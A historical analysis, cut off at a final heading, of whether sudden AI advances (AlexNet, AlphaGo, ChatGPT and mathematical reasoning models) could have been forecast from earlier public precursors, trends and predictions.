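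*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported records on half a dozen tests in February 2012. The most telling test, though probably the least famous, was a set of handwritten Chinese characters with 3,755 categories and about 940,000 training images. The ImageNet contest had far fewer categories, at 1,000, and somewhat more training images, at 1.2 million. So by early 2012 there was public evidence that the method could cope with many categories and a lot of data. The team had also done well on natural colour photographs, but these were only 32 by 32 pixels. None of the images it fed to its networks was larger than 48 by 48, while AlexNet took in images of 224 by 224, about 22 times as many pixels.

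Another clue came from speech recognition, where deep networks, though not convolutional ones, had already beaten the standard method on a small test and on more realistic tasks with large vocabularies. Constantin dates the jump in speech recognition to 2011.

The last and most direct precursor was *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012), which introduced dropout in July 2012, about three months before the contest result. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were among the co-authors. Near the end of its main results, the paper reports a test on the 2010 ImageNet pictures, scored by *top-1 error*, the share of pictures for which the program's first answer is wrong. The best published figure was 45.7%. A single deep network got 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it.

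Before AlexNet, a deep network already held the record on ImageNet pictures, and the result was public. But it beat the best system using hand-designed features by 3.3 percentage points, and it would have done worse than that system without dropout, a new training technique. AlexNet later reached an error rate of 37.5% on the same pictures, 8.2 points better than the system using hand-designed features.

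### Who had noticed

A few groups had clearly noticed, including LeCun's, those in Toronto and Switzerland, and the one in Bonn that published the 2010 paper on graphics processors. Some companies had noticed too, since Hinton and colleagues thank Google and Microsoft Research for funding.

Around 2012, most vision researchers assumed that a neural network would never learn to classify objects in natural photographs from labelled examples alone, according to the Toronto team's prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The team recalls that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators at around that time, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

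Records from the time mostly support this account, which deserves some suspicion because the winners wrote it after they had won. The contest's leading entries in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features, and Stallkamp and colleagues described such features as common in traditional computer vision.

The doubters also had decent reasons. Neural networks had disappointed their advocates in the 1980s, and networks with many layers had proved very hard to train. The successes since then were on digits, characters and road signs, which are small, usually centred in the image and often designed to be easy to tell apart. An ordinary photograph may show a dog from behind, half hidden by a sofa. Before July 2012 there was little public evidence that a method that worked on digits and signs would also work on photographs like that.

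The traffic-sign results were also easy to underrate. A simple classifier that used hand-designed features and needed little computing got 95.68% of the signs right. The winning networks were less than four percentage points better and needed far more computing. But they made only an eighth as many errors, and that ratio was the better clue to how they might perform on a harder task. The contest also took place at a neural networks conference, which many vision researchers would not have followed. That excuse was weaker by 2012, because Cireşan and colleagues published their February results at CVPR, one of the main vision conferences.

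Vision researchers changed their minds quickly once they saw the result on their own benchmark. In 2013, the vast majority of contest entries used deep convolutional networks.

### What an outsider could have predicted

The five questions for any jump have fairly full answers in this case:

| Question | Answer | Lead time before October 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest public version that worked | Bell Labs network for handwritten characters, 1989 | 23 years |
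| Best earlier number on the same measure | 25.8% top-5 error in 2011, with hand-designed features. The best for a deep network was 42.4% top-1 error, in July 2012 | About 1 year; 3 months |
| Niche users | Banks reading cheques, from June 1996 | 16 years |
| Trend extrapolation | 23.4% top-5 error for 2012 (the actual figure was 16.4%) | About 1 year |
| Written forecast | Scherer and colleagues, that faster chips now allowed convolutional networks to work on large natural photographs | 2 years |

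Scherer and colleagues were right in their forecast, and they named the combination that won. But they predicted only what would be feasible, and gave no error rate or date that anyone could have checked.

By September 2012, a careful outsider could have said with some confidence that deep convolutional networks worked on photographs, and that one had a good chance of winning if its makers entered. The size of the win was much harder to foresee. The July result, from the first deep network to hold a record on ImageNet pictures, had cut the record error by 7%. Applying the same cut to the 2011 winner's score gives about 24%, almost exactly what the old trend predicted, which suggests that the network's improvement was equal to about one year of ordinary progress.

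A different rule would have done better. On several of its tests, Cireşan's team had cut the best previous error by roughly the same proportion as AlexNet later did:

| Test | Best rival error | Deep network's error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters, from pen strokes | 7.61% | 5.61% | 26% |
| Chinese characters, from scans | 10.01% | 6.5% | 35% |
| Small colour photographs | 18.5% | 11.21% | 39% |
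| Traffic signs | 1.69% | 0.54% | 68% |
| ImageNet, 2012 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 37% |

Someone who assumed that the reduction on small photographs would carry over to large ones would have forecast an ImageNet error of about 16%, which is very close to the actual result. This is weak evidence that the jump was predictable, because such matches are easy to find in hindsight. The four earlier tests imply anything from 8% to 19%, and we choose the small photographs as the best guide partly because we know the answer. The forecast also depends on the method transferring to large photographs, which was the point in dispute. The July paper, the only direct evidence on that point, suggested a much smaller gain.

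## Go in 2016

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's research company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. Less than two years earlier, the author of a leading Go program had guessed that such a win was about ten years away.

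### The trend before AlphaGo

Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan for strong players. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before play begins. Professional ranks are much closer together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts each professional rank as a third of a stone, which puts the best professionals level with a hypothetical amateur 9 dan.

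The methods that had worked for chess failed at Go. A Go player can have more than 250 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for judging who was ahead in an unfinished game. From about 2006, programmers avoided needing such a formula by using Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many random games to the end from the current position and counts how often each possible move leads to a win. It spends more of its later random games on the moves that have done best so far, looking further ahead along those lines of play. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most wins.

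Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, describe the improvement that followed as dramatic. The new method also let programs benefit from faster computers, which had hardly helped them between 2000 and 2006. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that programs gained around one stone a year over the longer run on several measures, though unevenly. In a yearly challenge against strong teenage players in the 1990s, the handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but in another three years it did not change.

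By 2014 progress had slowed. The program Zen had reached 5 dan on KGS, an online Go server, by February 2012, according to the mailing-list post *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*. Early in 2014 another program, Crazy Stone, beat a top professional with a four-stone head start. computer-go.info counts this as 3½ stones, which puts Crazy Stone at about 5½ dan, only half a rank better than Zen two years earlier.

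Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put recent progress at about one dan a year and estimated that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, also guessed ten years, though he said he did not like to make predictions. At one dan a year, going from Crazy Stone's level to the top would take about a decade only if each professional rank counted as a full dan, which makes ten or eleven steps. But the gap was only 3½ stones, and programs improving by a stone a year would have closed it in late 2017.

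Other forecasters had got very different dates. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Hearn started from a 2008 game in which a program needed a nine-stone head start to beat a professional, who thought eight stones would have been hard. Doubling the computing power added about half a stone of strength, so a full stone required four times as much computing power, or about four years of progress in chips. Closing an eight-stone gap would therefore take 32 years. Hearn knew that this estimate ignored improvements in software, and was surprised that it was so long. At the overall trend of one stone a year, the same gap would close in eight years, in 2016. Brundage (2016) recalls in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated that kind of overall trend in 2011 and got 2015.

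### Two papers in December 2014

A Go position is a small grid with a black stone, a white stone or nothing at each point, so a program can treat it much like a picture. Researchers had tried convolutional networks on Go since 1994, without much success. After such networks won the ImageNet contest in 2012, two groups trained far deeper Go networks to predict the next move from positions in strong players' games.

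*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) describes a network that correctly predicted 44.4% of moves in one collection of games and 41.1% in another. The best earlier results were about 41% and 37%. Playing its predicted moves without looking ahead, the network won almost 90% of its games against GNU Go, an older program, but only 12% to 14% against Fuego, which used tree search. Clark and Storkey estimated that four days of training on one graphics processor had brought the network to 4 to 5 kyu, a level that takes most people years to reach.

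Ten days later, a group from DeepMind, the University of Toronto and Google Brain published better results in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang et al., 2014). The group included Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet. Their network predicted 55.2% of moves correctly, about the same as a 6-dan human given the same task. It beat GNU Go in 97% of games. Against Pachi, a strong program that used tree search, it won 47% of games when Pachi ran 10,000 random games per move, but only 11% when Pachi ran 100,000.

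Both groups said the next step was to let the network guide a tree search. Maddison and colleagues had already built a rough version, which beat the network alone in 87% of games. They expected the approach to produce "considerably stronger programs" as graphics processors improved.

Facebook worked on the same idea in public. In August 2015 it put its first program, darkforest, on the KGS Go server, where anyone could play it. Tian and Zhu (2015) updated their paper, *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, in January 2016, the day before Google announced AlphaGo. By then their best network held a rank of 3 dan without search. With search it held 5 dan, level with the best programs other than AlphaGo.

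The networks' results without search were:

| Network | Made public | Moves predicted | Wins against Pachi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey | December 2014 | 44.4% | – |
| Maddison and colleagues | December 2014 | 55.2% | 11% |
| Tian and Zhu | November 2015, updated January 2016 | 57.1% | 73% |
| AlphaGo | January 2016 | 57% | 85% |

(The two figures in a row do not always come from the same version of the network.)

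Move prediction hardly improved after December 2014, while playing strength improved enormously. Someone who tracked only the published prediction scores would have thought progress had nearly stopped. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) made prediction seem to have jumped, because it compared AlphaGo's 57% with a "previous record" of 44%. That was roughly Clark and Storkey's figure, but DeepMind's own researchers had helped to reach 55% thirteen months earlier.

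Some outsiders noticed the 2014 papers at once. MIT Technology Review wrote that one of the last bastions of human mastery was "about to fall", and the American Go E-Journal passed the report on to Go players in *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014). In *How Computers Might Conquer the Game of Go*, the economist Arnold Kling wrote that if the report was right, the world of Go was about to be "completely upended". Neither MIT Technology Review nor Kling gave a date, and the magazine added that Clark and Storkey had not suggested their method would beat the best players.

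### The matches and the size of the jump

AlphaGo used two main networks to guide its tree search. A policy network suggested promising moves, so the search could ignore most others. A value network estimated which side would win from a given position. DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million moves from human games, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself.

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, in London. It won all five formal games and three of five faster, informal games. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016. AlphaGo then played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March.

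Fan Hui was a professional of 2 dan, which computer-go.info's conversion puts at about 6⅔ on the amateur scale. A program that started at Crazy Stone's 5½ dan in early 2014 and gained a dan a year would have been at about 7 dan by October 2015. By that measure, beating Fan Hui was no jump at all. Lee was a 9-dan professional, so beating him was a gain of 3½ stones in two years. How early that was depends on the forecast:

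| Forecast or trend | Date it gives for a program at the top level | How early AlphaGo was |
|---|---|---|
| Yamashita's extrapolation, 2011 | 2015 | 1 year late |
| One stone a year from Crazy Stone's win | Late 2017 | 1½ years |
| Bostrom and Coulom, 2014 | About 2024 | 8 years |
| Pace from 2012 to 2014, a quarter of a stone a year | 2028 | 12 years |
| Hearn's estimate from hardware alone, 2008 | About 2040 | 24 years |

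The fourth row is shaky because it compares a rank on an online server with a single handicap game. Lee's 4–1 loss suggests that AlphaGo was somewhat stronger than he was, which would make the jump larger in every row, but five games are too few to show how much stronger.

### A decade early, or extra effort?

On the day DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, said it was at least a decade ahead of the trend. He took it as evidence that new algorithms can produce sudden gains in competence, a view he later defended in a long dispute with the researcher Paul Christiano.

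The decade probably came from forecasts like Coulom's, which Google and the press were quoting. Coulom made his forecast before the December 2014 papers, so it was out of date. Yudkowsky had better evidence in AlphaGo's 99.8% win rate against other programs. That is a lead of more than 1,000 points on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into points. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Win rates that close to 100% convert unreliably into points, and a program can beat similar programs more easily than it beats people. Even so, a lead that large is hard to explain by ordinary progress.

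Brundage, writing the day before the Lee match began, thought people should be somewhat less surprised by AlphaGo. He argued that it had far more people and hardware behind it than any earlier Go program, so comparing it with the old trend was unfair. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the earlier programs, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary ones, while Crazy Stone used no graphics processors. The smallest version of AlphaGo, with one graphics processor, was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen.

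His hardware figures agree surprisingly well with older data. AlphaGo's rating rose from about 2,200 Elo points with one graphics processor to well over 3,000 with 280, which is roughly 100 points for each of about eight doublings. Grace had found similar gains for older programs in 2013, though they shrank as the computers got larger. So anyone who knew in 2015 how much hardware DeepMind would use could have made a decent estimate of how much it would raise AlphaGo's rating.

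However, hardware does not explain the whole lead. The largest version of Facebook's program used 64 graphics processors and was about as strong as Zen and Crazy Stone. The single-machine version of AlphaGo used eight and was much stronger than either. It did have more ordinary processors than Facebook's program, 48 compared with 8, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The older programs also could not have reached AlphaGo's level just by buying more hardware, since their designs had no networks to run on graphics processors.

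Brundage's adjustment for data explains even less. AlphaGo learned from games on KGS, as did the networks of Clark and Storkey, Maddison and colleagues, and Facebook. Brundage admitted he had not yet checked what data the others used.

The remaining question is how much of the effort outsiders could have known about in advance. They knew that Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and the December 2014 paper showed that DeepMind had researchers working on Go who could train a network on 50 graphics processors at once. Facebook's work was public by the autumn of 2015. But outsiders could not have known how large DeepMind's team was or how large a machine it would use for matches. Even in February 2016, computer-go.info dated large corporate spending on Go to "early in 2016, and probably earlier but privately".

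An outsider in 2015 could therefore have predicted that progress would speed up, but not by how much. They should have moved their expected date earlier and given more weight to a very early one. According to Brundage, experts at a meeting on game AI about a year before had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress. At another conference in 2015, the games researcher Michael Bowling told him that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Brundage recalled both after the win over Fan Hui, so they deserve less weight than Yamashita's 2011 estimate.

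Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, deserves credit for arguing before the announcement that forecasters should track hardware, data and human effort separately. He did not apply this method to Go until after Fan Hui had lost. He then extended the relation between hardware and rating to the longer thinking time of the Lee match, and predicted that AlphaGo would play at close to Lee's level. This was a good forecast, but he made it only a day before the match. On the day of his forecast, the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning.

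### Unsurprised afterwards

Alex Irpan, who had spent two semesters researching tree search, wrote on 28 January 2016 that AlphaGo was "very impressive, but not surprising". He was not surprised because the December 2014 paper by Maddison and colleagues had shown that a network could play well without search. Since then, he wrote, the remaining problem had seemed to be combining such a network with tree search without using too much computing time.

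Irpan's post is good evidence that the precursor existed and that a fairly well-informed reader could understand it, but weaker evidence that he expected the win. He wrote it the day after the announcement and doesn't point to any earlier forecast, so we can't tell whether in 2015 he would have predicted a win in two years or eight. Hindsight can easily make the relevant paper stand out in a case like this.

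Irpan was also surprised by how much stronger the network had become by playing against itself. Its win rate against Pachi rose from 11% to 85%, while its move prediction stayed almost the same. Before reading the details, he had assumed that all of the improvement came from search, and he found the self-play result much more exciting than the link with search. The 2014 paper had therefore pointed to one half of AlphaGo, but the half he thought most important was still new to him.

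It did point to one half, 13 months before the announcement and 15 months before the Lee match. That was enough warning to be useful, and a reader in January 2015 had good reason to shorten Coulom's ten-year estimate considerably.

### Thirty years across the human range

Programs took much longer to reach the level where anyone outside the field would notice them. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968 and estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. She dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and a newer version then beat the one that had played him in 89 of 100 games. Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from beginner to superhuman play. Chess programs took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance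 range in chess* (2020). The early ratings in both games are rough.

These figures are consistent with a sudden jump at the end. For most of those decades, programs improved from bad to mediocre to good, and only Go players and programmers had much reason to care. Programs then went from strong amateur level to beating Lee in about two years.

Slow progress through the lower ranks also doesn't guarantee slow progress through the higher ones. Versions of AlphaGo that differed only in hardware ranged from amateur to professional strength. Brundage suggests that if DeepMind had waited another 10 or 20 years for faster computers, the same methods might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single step, without an intermediate match like the one against Fan Hui to serve as a warning.

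## ChatGPT in 2022

AlphaGo surprised people who followed Go programs closely, but ChatGPT surprised specialists mainly by its popularity. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and about two months later it had roughly 100 million users.

### How many people used it

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) confirms from OpenAI's records that ChatGPT passed a million registered users within five days of its launch.

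The more famous figure, 100 million users in January 2023, is much less certain. The investment bank UBS estimated it using website traffic data from the firm Similarweb (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Reuters). Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, gave the bank's estimate as 123 million. UBS also estimated 57 million users at the end of December 2022, according to the American think tank ITIF (2023). OpenAI's latest count is 1.2 billion (Free Press Journal, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*).

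| Date | Users | Unit | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | Over 1 million | Registered users | OpenAI |
| End of December 2022 | 57 million | Users | UBS (estimate) |
| January 2023 | 100 or 123 million | Monthly users or visitors | UBS (estimate) |
| November 2023 | Over 100 million | Weekly users, logged in | OpenAI |
| November 2024 | Almost 350 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
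| July 2025 | Over 700 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| Late 2026 | 1.2 billion | Active users | OpenAI |

A rough check supports the size of the January estimate. Similarweb's data showed about 13 million visitors a day that month. If 100 million people visited in total, the average visitor came on about four days, which is plausible for a novelty. OpenAI's weekly counts are more reliable, but Chatterji and colleagues warn that these somewhat overstate the number of people, because one person can have two accounts.

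### The earlier models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, could continue an opening sentence in fluent prose for a paragraph or two before it became incoherent. GPT-3, from May 2020, had more than a hundred times as many weights and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an interface that let developers' programs send text to the model and get text back. Until November 2021, developers had to join a waiting list to use it.

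GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued a text instead of answering it. If asked a question, it might write five more. To fix this, OpenAI had people write good answers for the model to imitate, then rank the model's own answers from best to worst. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

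John Schulman, who led the team that built ChatGPT, told Manke in an interview for the University of California that the idea went back to earlier OpenAI work on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI later applied it to summarizing text and, in January 2022, to following general instructions, with InstructGPT. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This result was probably the best public clue that a model could become far more usable without becoming much more capable.

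Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?* argues that ChatGPT changed the prompt from a piece of writing to finish into a question to answer. That is right for the general public, but the change had reached developers ten months earlier.

Google and Meta had research chatbots too. Google showed LaMDA, a model trained on dialogue, in May 2021 but kept it inside the company. It made headlines in June 2022, when the engineer Blake Lemoine claimed it was sentient. In August, Google began letting people on a waiting list try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations, and Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to anyone in the United States. Journalists soon got BlenderBot 3 to insult Meta's chief executive. In mid-November, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, but withdrew the demonstration after three days because the model made things up.

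| Precursor | Public from | Lead time | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 3 years 9 months | Could rarely follow a request |
| GPT-3 for developers | June 2020 | 2 years 5 months | Continued text instead of answering |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | 10 months | No chat window, and use cost money |
| BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | Under 4 months | Weak answers |
| Character.AI | September 2022 | 2½ months | Built mainly for chatting with invented characters |

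Ten weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Character.AI, a company founded by two former LaMDA researchers, already let anyone chat with its language model for free.

### Games, adverts, code and company

Several kinds of product had found real users before November 2022:

| Product | What it did | Users or money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon (2019) | Wrote the next scene of a text game after each move the player typed | About 100,000 players in the first week, over a million within a few months |
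| Jasper (2021) | Drafted adverts and blog posts | Valued by investors at $1.5 billion in October 2022 |
| GitHub Copilot (2021) | Suggested the next lines of a program | 1.2 million developers in the free preview, then about 400,000 subscribers in the first month of charging |
| Replika (2017) | Acted as a companion | About 250,000 paying users by early 2023 |
| XiaoIce (2014) | Acted as a companion, mostly in China | 660 million users by 2018, according to Microsoft |

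XiaoIce showed that huge numbers of people would talk to a machine, even though it did not run on a large language model in the modern sense and took many of its replies from a database.

In all these uses, as with the banks' cheque readers, mistakes did little harm or were easy to catch. A player can enjoy a plot that makes no sense, a copywriter can throw away nine drafts out of ten, and a programmer can run the code to see if it works.

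But these niches were a poor guide to what the wider public would want. Chatterji and colleagues used software to sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 by topic. Games and role play made up 0.4% of messages, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and programming 4.2%. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance (such as tutoring), looking for information, or writing. Only Jasper's niche overlapped with any of these, and even there about two-thirds of the writing requests were to change the user's own text, not to draft something new. These shares understate the total demand for code and companionship, because many of those users had specialised products by then. Even so, someone who had studied the niche products in 2022 would probably not have guessed that one message in ten would be a request for tutoring or teaching.

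The technology was on sale in niche products for only about two and a half years before it took off, from OpenAI's first offer of GPT-3 to developers until ChatGPT's boom. The consumer products that Bayus and colleagues listed took 14 years on average to take off, although the mobile phone took only three.

### What was new in November

Free access, a chat window and helpful answers had all existed before, but no widely available product had combined them with a strong general-purpose model. BlenderBot 3 was free, had a chat window and came from a famous company, yet few people kept using it. InstructGPT gave helpful answers, but to developers who paid by the word. The comparison is crude because the products also differed in other ways, but it suggests that neither easy access nor helpful answers would have been enough alone.

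The added training on conversations also helped with follow-up questions. Schulman told Manke that ChatGPT caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. He also thought it was "maybe slightly above threshold" in how rarely it made things up, and that users taught one another what it could do.

Schulman's remark about a threshold makes it harder to distinguish a surprise in capability from a surprise in adoption. If people abandon a chatbot that is wrong too often, a small gain in accuracy could produce an enormous gain in users. To predict that gain, a forecaster would need to know both the threshold and how fast accuracy was improving. Nobody seems to have measured the threshold beforehand, and Schulman offered his explanation only after ChatGPT had succeeded.

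### What OpenAI's staff expected

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that nobody at the company had found the chatbot really useful. Forbes reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. The company reversed that decision in November, after those tools failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had become popular.

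By Schulman's account, no one at OpenAI was very excited about the chatbot, partly because the company had already finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model. He recalled that 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tried the chatbot and "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it".

Liam Fedus remembered the trial more favourably. He told The Verge (2024) that about 10% of the testers used it every day, and a colleague recalled two who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. By Schulman's count of the testers, 10% is three or four people. The team later took this heavy use as a sign of lasting appeal, but a trial with such a small group of friends could hardly have shown whether the product would attract ten thousand users or a hundred million.

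Some employees did make numerical forecasts, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). They bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached one million users in five days. The story comes from one unnamed employee. If it is accurate, these are the best forecasts on record, because people made them before the launch and with full knowledge of the model.

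### Two surprises, five months apart

Language models surprised forecasters in 2022, but the clearest case came before ChatGPT. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* describes a mid-2021 contest in which superforecasters (people with proven records in forecasting tournaments) predicted the best benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected 57% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and the best model got 68%. They expected about 13% on MATH, a set of problems from school math contests, and the best model got 50%.

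The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model announced at the end of June. It was a huge jump in measured performance, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed. ChatGPT, released five months later, set no comparable record but was soon covered in newspapers around the world. Benchmark scores therefore showed a sudden jump in June but not in November, and user numbers showed the reverse.

Planned Obsolescence treats both the public's astonishment at ChatGPT and the forecasters' errors as evidence that progress had outrun expectations. The two surprises overlap, since Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly* that researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 thought several things ChatGPT could do were years away. But better forecasts of MATH scores would not have helped anyone predict how many people would use ChatGPT, which surprised even its developers.

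### Was a "ChatGPT moment" foreseeable?

*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an essay written after ChatGPT's release, argues that a "ChatGPT moment" became foreseeable somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The essay uses the term for a moment when people who had ignored AI suddenly feel where it is heading, which makes it easier to win support for policies on its risks. The claim is more about public attention than the number of users.

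The essay argues that anyone who expected language models to improve gradually, and companies to sell them, should have asked how the public would react to them. It would be inconsistent to predict that computers will hold fluent conversations but that nobody outside the field will take much notice. The essay compares this to a Covid forecast in which hospitals overflow and people keep going to restaurants.

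Some readers disagreed about what people had missed, and when. One had long treated gradual commercial deployment as the default, and pointed to their own publications from 2015 and 2018 on companies' financial incentives to keep deploying better systems, which would mean they foresaw this before GPT-2. However, someone can expect companies to deploy AI steadily without knowing when the public will notice, and the commenter granted that key details were missing. Another reader thought people had overlooked that AI would spread while it was still mediocre, because it would be so cheap. That fits ChatGPT rather well, since it ran on a weaker model than the one OpenAI had already finished.

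The essay seems right that such a moment was foreseeable "as a possibility at the very least". By the summer of 2020, AI Dungeon had drawn over a million players and GPT-3 was getting excited press coverage. But this is a weak claim, and the writer admits that hindsight bias may be at work. The essay offers no dated forecast from 2019 or 2020 of the kind it says people could have made. Anyone who took the excitement over GPT-3 to mean that the wider public would react within two years would have been wrong, and BlenderBot 3's brief fame and Galactica's short-lived demonstration would have looked like further evidence against the idea.

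### Predicting the scale and the date

The closest precedent for ChatGPT's user numbers was AI Dungeon, also a free toy built on a language model. It drew about 100,000 people in its first week, the same as the highest guess in OpenAI's betting pool, so that guess was reasonable. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator and a more recent precedent, had more than 1.5 million users when OpenAI dropped its waiting list in September 2022. Together, these precedents suggested that ChatGPT would get between a few hundred thousand and a few million users in its first couple of months. XiaoIce had reached hundreds of millions of users, but it took four years and spread through messaging apps that people already used.

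Word-of-mouth growth makes a product's eventual scale hard to predict, even after launch. If the OpenAI and UBS figures are comparable, ChatGPT grew from 1 million users on 5 December to 57 million on 31 December, doubling about every four and a half days. If it had doubled every six days, it would have ended the year with about 20 million users, and if every nine days, about 7 million. No trial with 40 friends could have distinguished between those rates. A week of public data might have, but ChatGPT's popularity had already surprised people by then.

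No outsider could have predicted ChatGPT's exact release date, because it depended on a decision that OpenAI reversed that autumn. According to The Verge, Schulman made the final decision only two weeks before the release.

By September 2022, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character.AI all had working chatbots. OpenAI had just cut the price of its largest GPT-3 model from 6 cents to 2 cents for roughly 750 words. At that price, giving a million people one free exchange of that length would cost $20,000. An outsider who put these facts together could reasonably have expected some company to offer the public a good free chatbot within a year or two.

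## Mathematics from 2022 to 2026

In March 2021 the best language models solved about 7% of a set of American high-school contest problems. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had posed in 1859. Companies announced most of the advances in between promptly but often withheld the models, so outsiders could read about many capabilities before they could test them.

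### School contests

Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) published 12,500 contest problems in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. Each problem has a final answer that a program can check. A computer science student who did not especially like mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

Scores rose so slowly with model size that, by the paper's extrapolation, a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to reach 40%. GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹². The paper concluded that relying on larger models alone would be impractical.

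Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, sixteen months later, with only 5.4 × 10¹¹ weights. The extrapolation failed because it varied only the size of the model. Google trained an existing language model further on scientific papers and web pages full of formulas, and had it write out its working. It also had the model attempt each problem many times and took the most common final answer. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can be the most common even on a problem that the model usually gets wrong. Minerva's single attempts were right only 34% of the time.

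### The parts of a reasoning model

Reasoning models, which work at length before answering, arrived with OpenAI's o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's previous model had solved 12% of the problems on that year's AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

Researchers had published the main ingredients well before that. Wei and colleagues put a few worked solutions before a question so that the model would write out its own steps (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022). This raised a large Google model's score on school word problems from 18% to 57% without further training. Writing out steps helps because each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can store intermediate results and build on them.

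Two months later, *STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2022) described a way to train a model on its own correct solutions. The model attempts a set of problems, and the researchers train it only on the solutions that end in the right answer. They then repeat the process with the improved model. If the model fails a problem, they tell it the answer and ask it to write a justification, which can also be added to the training set.

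The remaining ingredient was a reward for work that passes a check. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had a language model write many solutions to each problem. They trained a second model to score each step and used the scores to pick the best solution. This method solved 78% of a sample of the MATH problems.

| Ingredient | Public from | Lead time before o1 | Result at the time |
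|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | January 2022 | 2 years 7 months | 18% to 57% on school word problems |
| Training on successful solutions | March 2022 | 2 years 5 months | 6% to 11% on the same problems, with a small model |
| Checking each step | May 2023 | 1 year 3 months | 78% on a sample of MATH |

OpenAI did not publish its full training method for o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in January 2025. A model attempts each problem many times, and a program compares its final answers with the known one. Training then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely, without anyone showing the model how to reason. In DeepSeek's simplest version, this raised the model's score on the AIME from 16% to 71%.

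A careful reader in 2023 could have named all three ingredients, but would have had little reason to expect so much from combining them. The training method had only slightly improved a weak small model, and the step-checker had needed about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. Two hints suggested that OpenAI expected more, though neither included a score or a date. When the researcher Noam Brown joined the company in July 2023, he wrote publicly that he wanted to make the methods behind game-playing AI general, and pointed to how much AlphaGo gained from spending time computing its moves. That November, Reuters reported on an internal project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics and had made some staff very optimistic.

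### Olympiad medals and FrontierMath

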